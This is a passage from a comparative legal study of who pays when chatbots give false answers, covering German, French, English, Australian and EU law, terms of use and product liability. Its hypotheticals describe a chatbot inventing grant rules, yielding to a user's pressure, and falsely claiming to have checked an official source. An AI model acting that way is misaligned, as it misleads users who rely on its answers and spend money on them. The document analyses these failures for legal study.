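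If a private business had provided the chatbot, the duties that parties owe each other while negotiating a contract could produce the same result. The German lawyer Bahr, commenting on *Moffatt v Air Canada*, expects a similar outcome under German law but says many details are unsettled.

### Intentional harm and blind assertions

Section 826 has no list of protected interests. It makes people liable for any damage they intentionally cause in a way that offends common decency. The best-known recent example is Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice upheld an award of about €25,600 to a man who had paid €31,490 for a used minivan with this software. The difference was a deduction for the distance he had driven, and he had to return the minivan. His loss was a purchase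 he would not have made if he had known about the software, much like the shop owner's refit.

Intention has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech, and includes realising that damage may follow and accepting it. Someone who sees the risk but trusts that the damage will not happen is only negligent. A developer that has worked hard to reduce errors will say, usually truthfully, that it trusted its safeguards.

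German courts also have a doctrine about assertions made "into the blue", meaning without any factual basis. The standard example is a used-car dealer who assures a buyer that a car has never been in an accident, without having checked. The dealer may hope or even believe that this is true, but he is still deceitful if he pretends to have a basis for saying it. Courts have used similar reasoning under section 826 against experts who wrote reports without doing the necessary work. In England, *Derry v Peek* would protect the dealer if he honestly believed what he said.

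When a chatbot invents a clause under which a grant pays for shop refits, it presents the clause as fact without any basis, which on its face fits the doctrine very well. But section 826 requires a person with the necessary state of mind. In a company, one senior person has to meet all the conditions, and in 2016 the Federal Court of Justice refused to establish a company's intention by adding together what different people in it knew. The English Court of Appeal had also refused to do this in *Armstrong v Strain*.

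That person's knowledge would usually be too general. A manager knows that the chatbot will invent some facts, but also that the company has warned users about this. The used-car dealer is liable because he hides that he never looked, whereas the developer has disclosed the weakness. The doctrine therefore probably does not cover ordinary hallucinations by a chatbot with a clear warning.

It could apply to the deceptive version of the shop owner's case, in which the chatbot claims to have checked the grant body's official page. If a manager has seen tests in which 80% of such claims were false, a general warning about mistakes does not disclose the problem, because users would think the chatbot might have misread the page, not that it might never have opened it. A manager who releases the chatbot anyway is in much the same position as the dealer, except that the manager does not personally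 speak to each customer. No German court has decided whether that difference matters.

The Volkswagen ruling would also help a chatbot user with evidence. The car buyer could not know who had approved the software, but there were good reasons to think that senior managers had. The courts therefore expected Volkswagen to explain who had made the decision, and when it did not, they treated his allegation that senior managers were responsible as true. A chatbot user might make a similar argument if she could point to published tests of the same model, but she would need something more specific than the fact that the answer was false.

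### Misleading answers to consumers

Since 2022, German consumers have had another way to recover purely financial losses. Section 9(2) of the Unfair Competition Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz gegen den unlauteren Wettbewerb*) entitles them to damages if a business intentionally or negligently misleads them into a transaction they would not otherwise have made. They normally have one year to claim from when they knew the relevant facts or would have known them without gross negligence.

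Nobody in the Hamm case sought compensation for Aesthetify's false claims about its doctors, but a patient who had paid for treatment because the clinic's chatbot called the doctors specialists could have claimed under section 9(2) if the clinic had been negligent. In the judgment that Verbraucherzentrale NRW published, the court thought a careful business would have expected customers to ask about the doctors' qualifications and realised that the chatbot might invent an answer. It also thought the clinic could reasonably have prevented this before launching the chatbot.

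Aesthetify argued that people know chatbots are unreliable and check what they are told. The court found no evidence that people generally do this. It thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they believe machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed the chatbot if it had expected customers to distrust it. The Munich court similarly found that readers of a self-contained AI summary usually have no reason to check it. Both courts were more sympathetic to people who rely on AI than English judges are likely to be if they follow *Steel v NRAM*.

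The Hamm court did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question, because the questions put to Aesthetify's chatbot were neutral. In the basic version of her case, the shop owner pressed the chatbot until it agreed with her, so she would need a court to decide that question. According to CMS, the clinic may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Section 9(2) poses a simpler problem for the shop owner. She ordered the refit for her business, so she is not a consumer. A homeowner who asked about a grant for insulation would be a consumer, but he would still have to show that the answer was connected with the developer's own trade. A false answer about a grant offered by somebody else does not obviously promote the developer's services. The statement "I have checked the official page" is a better candidate, because it describes the service the developer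 provides.

Austria has a similar claim, but JUSLINE's *§ 16 UWG Anspruch auf Schadenersatz* shows that it covers only "positive" damage, meaning money or value the consumer has lost, not missed profits. Under section 1300 of Austria's civil code, an expert who gives bad advice "for reward" is liable for carelessness, while any other adviser is liable only for harm caused knowingly. Austrian courts interpret "reward" broadly to include advice that is not purely selfless. A company that offers a free chatbot to attract paying subscribers might therefore be giving advice for reward, so the difference between variants A and B could be smaller than it looks.

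### France's general clause

Under article 1240 of the French Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage to another person must repair it, and article 1241 adds that carelessness is enough. This rule is a general clause, which means it covers any damage caused by fault without listing protected interests. A French court would ask whether the developer had behaved as a reasonable company would, whether its fault had caused the shop owner's loss, and whether the loss was certain. She would not also have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care.

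These requirements can be hard to meet. As in England, a false answer would not usually prove fault, so she would have to show that the developer had tested or designed the chatbot badly. The loss must also follow directly from the fault. A court might decide that she had really ordered the refit because she was determined to have it, or it might reduce her damages because she ignored the chatbot's correct first answer.

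French law is more flexible about uncertain causation, because courts can compensate the loss of a chance. In the earlier example, the released chatbot gave in to her argument in 60% of tests and a carefully trained version in 55%. An English court would award nothing, because the careful version would have held firm only 45% of the time. In France, she could ask for 45% of her loss:

0.45 × £12,000 = £5,400.

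The developer would reply that even its careless version held firm in 40% of the tests, so its fault had cost her only five percentage points:

(0.45 − 0.40) × £12,000 = £600.

The developer's calculation fits the idea of a lost chance better, because it measures what the claimant lost through the carelessness. She would still receive something, and small awards to many users could total more than one English judgment for the full amount, though few people would sue for £600.

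A claimant also cannot use the general clause to sue a defendant for breaking a contract between them. Notes from the Université d'Orléans give the example of a restaurant that serves spoiled food. The restaurant has been careless, but a customer must sue on the contract rather than under article 1241. If the shop owner accepted the developer's terms of use, her claim in variant A or B would probably be in contract too.

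This matters because French contract damages normally cover only foreseeable loss. According to the other notes from the Université d'Orléans, neither this limit nor any clause restricting liability applies if the breach was intentional. Under article 1231-3 of the code, the test is what the parties could foresee when they made the contract, so a developer could argue that it knew nothing about a £30,000 refit when she opened her account. She would answer that anybody selling an assistant for everyday questions can foresee that users will spend money because of its answers. That is a good argument that the kind of loss was foreseeable, but a weaker one that its size was.

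### Suing over somebody else's contract

The investor in variant D has no contract with the developer, so he can use article 1240. French courts also let him rely on a breach of the shop owner's contract. The leading case is *Boot Shop* (2006). The owners of a commercial building had let it to a company, Myr'Ho, which put another company, Boot Shop, in charge of the business there. Boot Shop had no contract with the owners but complained that they had not maintained the premises. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that an outsider to a contract can sue in tort over a breach that has caused him damage. The case is the first text in Brena and Dercourt's teaching pack, *La responsabilité délictuelle en cas de manquement contractuel invoqué par un tiers*.

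The court confirmed this in 2020 in *Bois Rouge*, which somewhat resembles *Spartan Steel*. A fire at a power station on the island of Réunion interrupted the energy supply to a sugar factory. Another sugar company processed part of the factory's cane under an agreement to help in such emergencies, which cost it money. The second company's insurer covered the loss and then sued the power company. The lower court rejected the claim because the insurer had not proved any fault apart from the failure to supply energy. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision because the insurer did not have to prove any fault beyond the breach of the supply contract. RDC (2024) notes that French academics had widely criticised this treatment of breach of contract.

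One objection was that outsiders were better off than the customer, who had to accept the contract's limits on liability, while outsiders could rely on its promises and ignore those limits. Lextenso (2024) calls this a considerable advantage and regards a ruling of July 2024 as a major turning point. In that case, a handling company damaged a machine that belonged to an outsider to its contract, and the court of appeal refused to apply the contract's limits on liability to the outsider (Cour de cassation, *Com. 3 juill. 2024, FS-B, n° 21-14.947*, 2024). The Cour de cassation held that an outsider who relies on a breach of contract has to accept the contract's conditions and limits.

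A December 2025 ruling is closer to a case about advice. A company and its manager sued a firm after a tax reassessment, though the manager was not a party to the company's contract. CNB's *Contrat patrimoine* (2026) reports that the court confirmed the 2024 rule and extended it to clauses that require conciliation or set time limits for claims.

The investor can therefore rely on the developer's promises to the shop owner but may recover no more than she could. If the terms validly limit liability to a small sum, his claim for £12,000 is worth little. Morgan Lewis' *Tortious Liability of Contracting Parties Toward Third Parties* (2026) asks whether such clauses also bind outsiders who had legitimate reasons not to know the contract's contents. The investor received only a forwarded answer, so he could argue that he had never seen the terms, though the developer would reply that they were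 on its website.

He could avoid the limits by proving that the developer's conduct was a fault independently of the contract. That would mean proving the sort of careless testing or design that the shop owner would have to prove in tort. This is hard, but in England his claim would almost certainly fail before the court considered the evidence.

### The four variants in three countries

The table shows the probable results if the chatbot gave its wrong answer without pressure from the shop owner. Product liability statutes and EU rules on consumer contracts could change some of these results.

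| Variant | England | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: free general chatbot | Probably fails: no duty of care | Tort claim fails; claim on an implied contract is doubtful | Open: she must prove fault, probably under the contract |
| B: paid general chatbot | Doubtful: depends on duty and the contract's terms | Possible: if she proves a breach, the developer must disprove fault | Possible: normally limited to foreseeable loss |
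| C: grant body's own chatbot | Probably succeeds if the body was careless | Probably succeeds under the rules on state liability | Probably succeeds, in an administrative court |
| D: answer forwarded to an investor | Almost certainly fails: no duty of care | Probably fails: outside the contract's protection | Open: he can sue over the breach, but the contract's limits may bind him |

In France, variant C would go to the administrative courts because the grant body is a public authority. These courts do not apply article 1240, but they treat wrong information from an authority as a fault and can reduce damages if the claimant should have checked.

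The countries differ most over variant D and least over variant C. A business or public body that answers questions about its own rules risks liability in all of them, so the differences matter most to developers of general chatbots. Chinese law is closer to the German approach, since the Hangzhou court also distinguished purely economic interests from absolute rights.

### A comparison of thirteen countries

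The most thorough study of how European countries treat these losses is *Pure Economic Loss in Europe* (2003), edited by Mauro Bussani and Vernon Palmer. They asked legal experts on 13 national systems how their courts would decide the same 20 hypothetical cases, including cut power cables, a closed motorway, a wrong job reference and an auditor's mistake. *The notion of pure economic loss and its setting* explains that Bussani and Palmer left the term "pure economic loss" out of the questions because some countries do not recognise it. They also changed the victim or the defendant's state of mind while keeping the other facts the same, to find out where each system began to refuse compensation.

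The editors then sorted the answers into "yes", "no" and "problematical". *Summary and survey of the cases and results* (2009) describes this as a cautious procedure, in which an answer counted as a clear yes or no only if the expert had given it with confidence. The editors also recorded whether compensation would come from tort, contract or something else. This was sensible, because a study of tort law alone would have made Germany look harsher than it is.

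They divided the countries into three groups:

- Liberal systems, which have no general objection to compensating pure economic loss: Belgium, France, Greece, Italy and Spain.
- Pragmatic systems, which proceed case by case: England, Scotland and the Netherlands.
- Conservative systems, which protect listed interests or otherwise restrict recovery: Austria, Finland, Germany, Portugal and Sweden.

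Civil law countries appear in all three groups, so Bussani and Palmer (2009) say in *General conclusions of the study* that this is not simply a dispute between civil law and common law. A German lawyer may agree more with an English lawyer than with a French one about liability for a chatbot's careless answer. Sweden's legislation is more restrictive than Germany's and allows only victims of crime to recover for pure economic loss, though Swedish courts have made exceptions.

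The experts' answers agreed more than the rules might suggest. Every system in the study allowed recovery of financial loss that follows from injury or property damage, though the countries disagreed about when the connection was close enough. All of them also compensated pure economic loss inflicted intentionally, if the conduct was culpable, immoral or contrary to public policy. They disagreed about pure economic loss caused by negligence. If a manager knowingly used a chatbot to deceive customers, the victims could expect a remedy in all these countries, provided they could prove the deception, but if the manager had only been careless, the outcome would depend heavily on the country.

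Parisi, Palmer and Bussani (2005) argued in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss* that the European outcomes fit what economic analysis would recommend, even though the courts do not use economic tests. Their evidence was about how courts decide cases, so it cannot establish that the decisions made anybody more careful.

The original study has the same limit. An expert can predict that a French investor would win without knowing how many investors sue, how much they receive or whether advisers in Paris make fewer mistakes than advisers in Berlin. The predictions are also more than twenty years old and do not cover AI-generated statements. The French ruling of 2024 has since reduced what some outsiders can recover.

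### Whether AI companies behave differently in these countries

Neither the comparative studies nor the German rulings provide evidence that developers take more care with French users than with German ones, as one might expect if liability made chatbots more honest. There is also reason to doubt that they do, because training a separate model for each country would be expensive. A developer is more likely to change its terms, warnings or safety filters than the model's general tendency to agree with people.

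Comparing Belgium with the Netherlands would be a better test than comparing France with Germany, where users write in different languages and a model may be less accurate in one of them. Bussani and Palmer put Belgium and the Netherlands in different groups, but both are in the EU and millions of people in each speak Dutch. A researcher could ask the same chatbots the same questions about grants and taxes from Antwerp and Rotterdam, object to the correct answers, and count how often the chatbots changed them. If the chatbots behaved identically in both cities, the general clause would probably not be affecting how developers configure them for each country. It might still affect the shared model, if developers designed it for the strictest country they sell in.

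In the German cases, companies did correct particular falsehoods after a complaint. Aesthetify switched its chatbot off as soon as it received the consumer association's warning letter. Google's summaries later included a warning not to confuse one of the publishers with the dubious business, although the Munich court found that Google had not checked the disputed text even after the publishers complained. In both cases the claimants wanted an injunction, which did not require proof of financial loss. The courts threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each further violation, compared with the €260 Aesthetify had to pay.

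Even in a country that is cautious about pure economic loss, injunctions may therefore give companies a stronger reason to correct a known falsehood than the small risk of having to compensate a user does. They are less suited to a general fault such as sycophancy, because a court can only forbid conduct that it can describe precisely. Even Aesthetify's repair was crude, because it stopped the false claims about the two doctors but also stopped the chatbot from truthfully telling customers that some of the clinic's other doctors were specialists.

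## What contracts, disclaimers and consumer law add

Most people who use a chatbot have accepted its developer's terms of use, usually without reading them. A lawyer advising the shop owner would start with those terms, because contract law has no general rule against recovering purely financial loss. If the developer promised to take care and didn't, she could claim her £12,000 without meeting the conditions in *Caparo*. But the developer wrote the contract, which may limit her claim to $100.

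### What the terms of use provide

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026 and cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. They tell users to check the chatbot's output before using or sharing it, and warn them not to treat it as "a sole source of truth" or a substitute for professional advice. The US version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 30 July 2026, tells users not to rely on Google's services for financial or legal advice unless the extra terms for a service allow it.

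Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, forbid users to rely on its chatbot, Claude, when buying or selling securities or seeking advice about financial products. An investor who follows Claude's share tip therefore breaches the contract, even if they lose no money.

All three companies exclude lost profits, but the shop owner's £12,000 was money she spent rather than profit she failed to earn, so the caps on total liability matter more to her. OpenAI and Google cap liability at the fees paid over 12 months, and Anthropic at the fees paid over six. Each sets a minimum for people who have paid little or nothing. European users get different terms. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* set no cap for consumers but do cap liability for business use, while the UK version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) keeps a cap in pounds.

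| Terms | Cap for a free user | Cap after a year at 20 a month | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe | $100 | $240 | Arbitration, with exceptions |
| OpenAI, Europe, consumers | None | None | Local courts |
| OpenAI, Europe, business use | $100 | $240 | San Francisco courts |
| Anthropic, general terms | $100 | $120 | San Francisco courts |
| Anthropic, UK consumers | £100 | £120 | UK courts |
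| Google, United States | $200 | $240 | Santa Clara County courts |

In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the judge. OpenAI lets users opt out within 30 days of opening an account, or go to a small claims court instead, but they may not join a class action. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, one arbitrator hears them in batches of up to 50. A full batch of free users could win at most:

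50 × $100 = $5,000.

That is much less than the shop owner lost on her own.

Some users also promise to protect the company from other people's claims (an indemnity). OpenAI asks this of businesses, and Anthropic asks it of everyone who accepts its general terms. In variant D, if an investor sued the developer, the shop owner might therefore have to pay the developer's costs. She had also broken the terms by forwarding the answer without checking it.

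The companies take the same approach to newer products that deal directly with money. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, describe ChatGPT for Financial Services as "for informational purposes only". They also make users responsible for transactions by Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, which can buy things for them.

### Whether a free user has a contract worth enforcing

English courts enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, but this need not be money. A free user lets OpenAI use her conversations to improve its models unless she opts out, and accepts restrictions on how she uses the service. A court would probably think these were enough. OpenAI is unlikely to argue otherwise, since it tells European users that they form a contract by using the service, and it needs that contract to enforce its cap on liability.

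A contract helps a user only if the developer promised something useful. Outside Europe, OpenAI supplies its services "as is", without a warranty that they are accurate, so a free user loses rights and gains very little. In Europe, OpenAI promises to provide its services with "reasonable skill and care", with no exception for free accounts. A homeowner who asked ChatGPT about a grant for insulation could rely on this promise without showing that OpenAI knew how she meant to use the answer. She would still have to prove that OpenAI had been careless in designing or testing the chatbot, and explain why she acted on an answer she had agreed to check.

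Read literally, OpenAI's liability clause for European consumers is surprisingly generous. If OpenAI has acted with professional diligence, it accepts responsibility only for loss caused by its breach of the terms "or" loss that was reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted them. The second category includes foreseeable loss that OpenAI caused without breaching the terms. A court might decide that the clause only limits liability that has some other legal basis, but English and EU law both require judges to resolve real ambiguity in the consumer's favour.

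The shop owner is worse off than the homeowner because she asked about her business. The addendum for business use overrides the consumer terms where they conflict, so she keeps the promise of skill and care but can recover no more than $100 on a free account. California law governs her claim, and she has to bring it in San Francisco. The homeowner could sue in her local court for everything she lost, even if both had received the same wrong answer from the same chatbot.

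With Claude, the homeowner and the shop owner would be in more similar positions. Anthropic accepts responsibility to UK consumers for foreseeable loss from its negligence, but the £100 minimum cap applies to the homeowner too. The shop owner should not have used the consumer service for her refit, because its UK terms rule out business use.

### Legal limits on caps and disclaimers

The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 now mainly protects businesses. A business that uses a contract or notice to exclude or limit its liability for negligence has to show that doing so is reasonable. If it sets a cap, the court considers whether the business could have afforded a larger sum or insured against the liability.

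*Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989) is the best guide to how the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 applies to advice. Mrs Smith bought a house for £18,000 after a surveyor working for her building society reported that it needed no essential repairs. He had missed an unsupported chimney, which later fell through the roof. The society's forms disclaimed responsibility for the report, much as Heller's letter had in *Hedley Byrne*. The House of Lords held that the Act applied even to a disclaimer meant to prevent a duty from arising, and that this one was unreasonable. The judges considered whether the parties had equal bargaining power, whether she could realistically have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the task was, and who could more easily bear the loss. They thought a surveyor might reasonably disclaim liability for industrial property or a very expensive house.

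Several of these factors favour the shop owner. She could not negotiate with OpenAI, and she could bear a £12,000 loss far less easily than the company could. But she could have checked the answer by phoning the grant body for free, whereas Mrs Smith would have had to pay for a second survey. The surveyor had also charged a fee to inspect one house, while OpenAI answers questions on almost any subject, often for free. A court could reasonably uphold some cap on liability for a free account, though $100 is very low for a company of OpenAI's size.

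She may not be able to argue this, because the 1977 Act does not usually apply to a contract governed by foreign law. An English court would still apply it if OpenAI had chosen California law mainly to avoid the Act, but a company based in San Francisco has an obvious innocent reason for the choice. California's Civil Code stops people from excluding liability for their own fraud or deliberate harm, and in *New England Country Foods v VanLaw* (2025) the state's Supreme Court applied this to caps on liability too. A cap on liability for ordinary negligence usually stands. Her claim over a sycophantic answer would probably be worth $100, though she could still recover the full £12,000 if she proved fraud.

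The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives UK consumers more protection. If a contract is closely connected with the UK, a company cannot avoid the Act's rules on unfair terms by choosing California law. A trader who supplies a service must use reasonable care and skill, and cannot exclude this duty or cap liability below the price paid. A higher cap must be fair, meaning it must not, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The Act's rules on digital content mostly cover content that somebody has paid for, and English courts have not settled whether a chatbot is digital content or a service. A free user has a stronger claim under OpenAI's express promise.

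EU rules are similar. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a consumer is not bound by an unfair standard term, and the directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a supplier performs badly. The directive does not protect businesses, but some national laws do. German courts review standard terms between businesses, and article 1171 of the French Civil Code voids non-negotiable terms that create a significant imbalance between the parties. To rely on either country's law, the shop owner would first have to persuade a German or French court not to apply California law.

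The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770) applies whether consumers pay money or provide personal data, so it covers many free chatbots. The supplier must provide the quality that consumers can reasonably expect, taking its advertising into account. The supplier can depart from that standard only if the consumer expressly and separately accepts a specific shortcoming. A general warning in the terms of use probably does not meet that requirement. The homeowner could demand a repair or end the contract, but neither would bring back the money she spent on insulation. The directive leaves damages to national law. In Germany, she could claim them under section 280, which requires the developer to disprove fault.

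Deployers' disclaimers face the same kind of control. In Business Times' *Chatbot glitches* (2025), two Singapore lawyers argue that a bank or retailer could not reasonably disclaim responsibility for its chatbot's errors under Singapore's version of the 1977 Act. They rely partly on a ruling that sanctioned a lawyer for citing invented cases without checking them. That ruling helps claimants less than the article suggests, because lawyers owe special duties to courts and, if trusting AI without checking it is careless, the customer may have been careless too. New York legislators have proposed a bill that would directly target certain chatbot disclaimers.

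In variant C, the grant body might put a notice on its website saying it is not responsible for the chatbot's answers. The 1977 Act also applies to public authorities, and the body would struggle to justify a blanket disclaimer about its own rules. It would do better with a message beside the answer telling her to get written confirmation before spending money. That would make it unreasonable for her to rely on the chatbot, so the body might not need a disclaimer.

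### When a seller's chatbot wins a sale

English law is much tougher on businesses whose false statements persuade someone to sign a contract with them. Suppose a chatbot on the builder's website had told the shop owner that the grant would pay for the refit, and she had hired the builder because of it. She could sue under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 without establishing a duty of care or proving carelessness. To avoid liability, the builder would have to prove that it believed the statement, and had reasonable grounds to, until she signed.

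*Howard Marine v Ogden* (1978) shows how hard it can be for a business to prove that it had good reason to believe what it said. A manager told contractors that his company's barges could carry 1,600 tonnes, a figure he remembered from Lloyd's Register. The Register was normally reliable but wrong about these barges, and the company's own shipping documents gave the correct figure of 1,055 tonnes. The manager was honest, but a majority of the Court of Appeal held the company liable because it had not shown a good enough reason to prefer the Register to its own documents. A business whose chatbot contradicts the rules on its own website would have the same problem.

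The shop owner's fraud claim is weaker because no human thought about the chatbot's sentence. Under section 2(1), the same fact hurts the builder, which has to prove a belief that nobody may have held. The builder would probably point to its tests of the chatbot, and a court would have to decide whether general confidence in a system counts as believing a particular answer. Courts also measure damages under section 2(1) as they do for fraud, so she could claim the £12,000. As in variant C, a court would probably treat the chatbot's answer as the company's own.

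The section does not help her in any of the four main variants. The grant body in variant C sold her nothing. In variant B, she bought her subscription before the chatbot answered her question, so the answer did not persuade her to subscribe. An advertisement saying that the chatbot "checks official sources" might have persuaded her, but she would then have to link the cost of a refit to her decision to subscribe.

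### Australia's ban on misleading conduct

Australian law offers the most direct way to claim without proving a duty of care. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids misleading or deceptive conduct "in trade or commerce", and section 236 lets anyone who loses money because of such conduct claim damages within six years. The claimant does not have to be a consumer or prove negligence or dishonesty. The councils that sued Standard & Poor's in *Bathurst* also succeeded under equivalent rules for financial services.

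The shop owner would argue that the developer misled her because its commercial product gave her a false answer. If the chatbot had made a prediction, such as "the grant will cover your refit", a court would treat it as misleading unless the developer produced evidence of reasonable grounds for it. The developer's best reply is that users know chatbots make mistakes. Courts consider the conduct as a whole, so a prominent warning can stop a statement from being misleading. In *Butcher v Lachlan Elder Realty* (2004), an estate agent escaped liability for a wrong survey diagram in its brochure because the brochure made clear that the agent was only passing on information from others.

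Google won a similar argument in *Google v ACCC* (2013). The High Court of Australia held that Google had not itself misled anyone by displaying misleading advertisements, because advertisers had written them and users would understand that. A chatbot developer would find this harder to argue, since nobody else writes the chatbot's answers. No Australian court seems to have decided whether an answer to one user counts as the developer's conduct, but the Munich court's view of Google's summaries would support the shop owner.

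As in Germany, a general warning about mistakes would give the developer little protection in the deceptive version of her case. She could win under section 18 by comparing the answer with the activity log, without having to prove that a manager knew about the problem.

If the claimant was also careless, the court could reduce her damages, unless the developer acted fraudulently or meant to cause the loss. Australian courts do not let a contract simply exclude liability for misleading conduct, but they have disagreed about whether it can cap that liability. Australia's controls on unfair terms protect small businesses as well as consumers. In *Karpik v Carnival* (2023), the High Court refused to enforce a ban on class actions in a cruise company's American terms.

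The Australian route is weak in variant C because a public body that gives out grants may not be acting in trade or commerce. The shop owner might then have to rely on negligence. In variant D, the investor could sue without having dealt with the developer, but he would need to show that the developer's conduct had misled him and that his loss did not come solely from trusting the shop owner.

### Who can sue elsewhere

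The UK also bans misleading commercial practices, now through the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Regulators can enforce the ban, but private claims still depend on rules from 2014. A consumer who was misled into a contract with a trader, or into paying one, can cancel within 90 days or get a discount, and can claim damages for further financial loss. The trader has a defence to the damages claim if it took all reasonable precautions. A homeowner misled by an insulation firm's chatbot could use these rules, but a user of a free general chatbot could not, because she bought nothing from its developer.

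Since 2022, the EU has required member states to give consumers remedies, including compensation, for unfair commercial practices. Germany does this in section 9(2), which, like the UK rules, does not protect the shop owner.

In the United States, only the government can sue under the federal ban on deceptive practices, but every state has its own consumer statute. They vary a great deal:

- Massachusetts lets businesses sue as well as consumers, and its courts at least double the damages for knowing or wilful deception.
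- Texas treats companies with assets below $25 million as consumers, but the claimant must have bought or leased something, or tried to.
- New York allows anyone injured by deceptive conduct to sue, provided the conduct was aimed at consumers generally.
- California gives damages under one statute only to people buying for personal or household use. Under another, businesses can sue but can recover only what the defendant took from them.

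California's rule matters most because all three companies choose California law in their US terms. The developer of a free chatbot took no money from the shop owner. The builder has her £30,000 and did nothing wrong.

The table applies these rules to a wrong answer that she did not press for, with OpenAI's European terms in the English column.

| Variant | Contract and consumer law in England | Misleading conduct in Australia |
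|---|---|---|
| A: free general chatbot | Promise of care, but a $100 cap and California law | Arguable without proof of carelessness |
| B: paid general chatbot | The same, with a cap of up to a year's fees | Arguable without proof of carelessness |
| C: grant body's own chatbot | No contract, but the body must justify any disclaimer | Doubtful: perhaps not trade or commerce |
| D: answer forwarded to an investor | No contract claim, and the shop owner may owe an indemnity | Possible, if the developer's conduct misled him |

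### Passing liability to deployers

When a business builds a chatbot on another company's model, a second contract, between the two companies, determines who ultimately pays. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and warn its own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. Anthropic agrees to cover claims that its outputs infringe intellectual property, but not claims that they are false. It excludes lost profits and limits its liability, including for negligence, to the customer's fees over the previous 12 months. European customers must arbitrate disputes in Dublin, and others in San Francisco.

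The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* is similar, except that its cap does not protect a party guilty of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, the version dated 1 January 2026 still has a 12-month cap, excludes lost profits and requires arbitration. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* leave businesses to choose suitable "factuality tools".

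Suppose the grant body pays a developer £3,000 a year for a model, and its chatbot misleads ten shop owners, who each lose £12,000. If the body has to compensate all of them, it owes £120,000. The most it could recover from the developer is:

£3,000 / £120,000 = 2.5%.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised such arrangements. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, concludes that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm, and has called for an AI bill and a new regulator. It was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and access to remedies, so its finding applies to financial loss only by analogy.

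The opposing argument is that businesses can decide who should carry a risk. A deployer knows what its chatbot is for and how much a mistake could cost, while the developer sells the same model to a florist and a bank. If the developer had to cover the bank's losses, it would charge everyone more, including the florist. In *Photo Production v Securicor* (1980), a security guard started a fire that destroyed the factory he was patrolling, at a cost of £615,000. The House of Lords upheld a clause protecting his employer, which charged less than £9 a week. Lord Wilberforce thought that commercial parties that had similar bargaining power and could insure should be free to divide the risks as they liked.

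That reasoning suits a bank that can negotiate and run its own tests better than a small charity that has to accept the standard terms and cannot inspect the model. Business Times advises deployers to demand warranties of accuracy and indemnities for hallucinations, but the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic offer neither. The type of honesty failure also affects how much a deployer can do to prevent it. A deployer can give its chatbot the correct grant rules and test it on them, so it is well placed to prevent a wrong answer about its own scheme. It has much less control over sycophancy, a model's general tendency to give in when users argue, because that comes from the developer's training. The committee's principle would therefore put more of the loss from sycophancy on developers than current contracts do.

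A law making developers directly liable to users might not, by itself, make developers bear the loss. The 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement lets it require a customer to cover outsiders' claims over the application the customer built. If Parliament let the shop owner sue OpenAI over the grant body's chatbot, OpenAI could try to recover the damages it paid her from the grant body. Courts often want clear wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence, but a company that drafts its own standard terms can include that wording.

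## Product liability statutes and proposed chatbot liability laws

From 9 December 2026, the EU's product liability rules clearly cover AI systems, but they compensate only certain kinds of damage, and money lost through bad advice is not one of them. If it were, product liability law would spare the shop owner many of her problems with duties of care and terms of use. A manufacturer has to pay for the damage its defective product causes even if it was careful and never dealt with the victim, and in the EU no contract term can limit what it owes.

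### What the new EU Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law that left lawyers arguing about whether software was a product. The new definition of a product includes software, even if users pay nothing for it or use it online. The developer of a chatbot counts as its manufacturer, and so does a business that presents the chatbot as its own.

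A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the Directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely, unless the company proves otherwise. These rights would help a chatbot user, who normally knows nothing about the developer's tests.

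Article 6 restricts compensation to "only the following types of damage":

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data, except data used for professional purposes

The preamble to the European Union's Product Liability Directive states that "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination, should not by themselves trigger liability". A victim of damage that the Directive covers can still recover the resulting financial losses, much as the steel factory recovered its profit on the spoiled melt. For example, if a chatbot tells a homeowner that a wall is safe to remove and the ceiling injures him, he can claim his lost earnings. The Directive would not compensate a shop owner for stock damaged in the same way, because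 the stock is purely business property.

The new protection for data creates odd distinctions. Suppose an AI agent is tidying a man's laptop and deletes the only copy of the key to his cryptocurrency. He might recover the value of the coins, because losing access to them arguably results from the destruction of personal data. If the agent had sent the same coins to the wrong address, his loss would be purely financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the losses themselves, and notes that the Directive does not cover lost money.

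Adding financial loss to the list in article 6 might not be enough to help the shop owner. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and the preamble distinguishes safety from fitness for use. A chatbot that gets grant rules wrong performs poorly, but it would be hard to call it unsafe.

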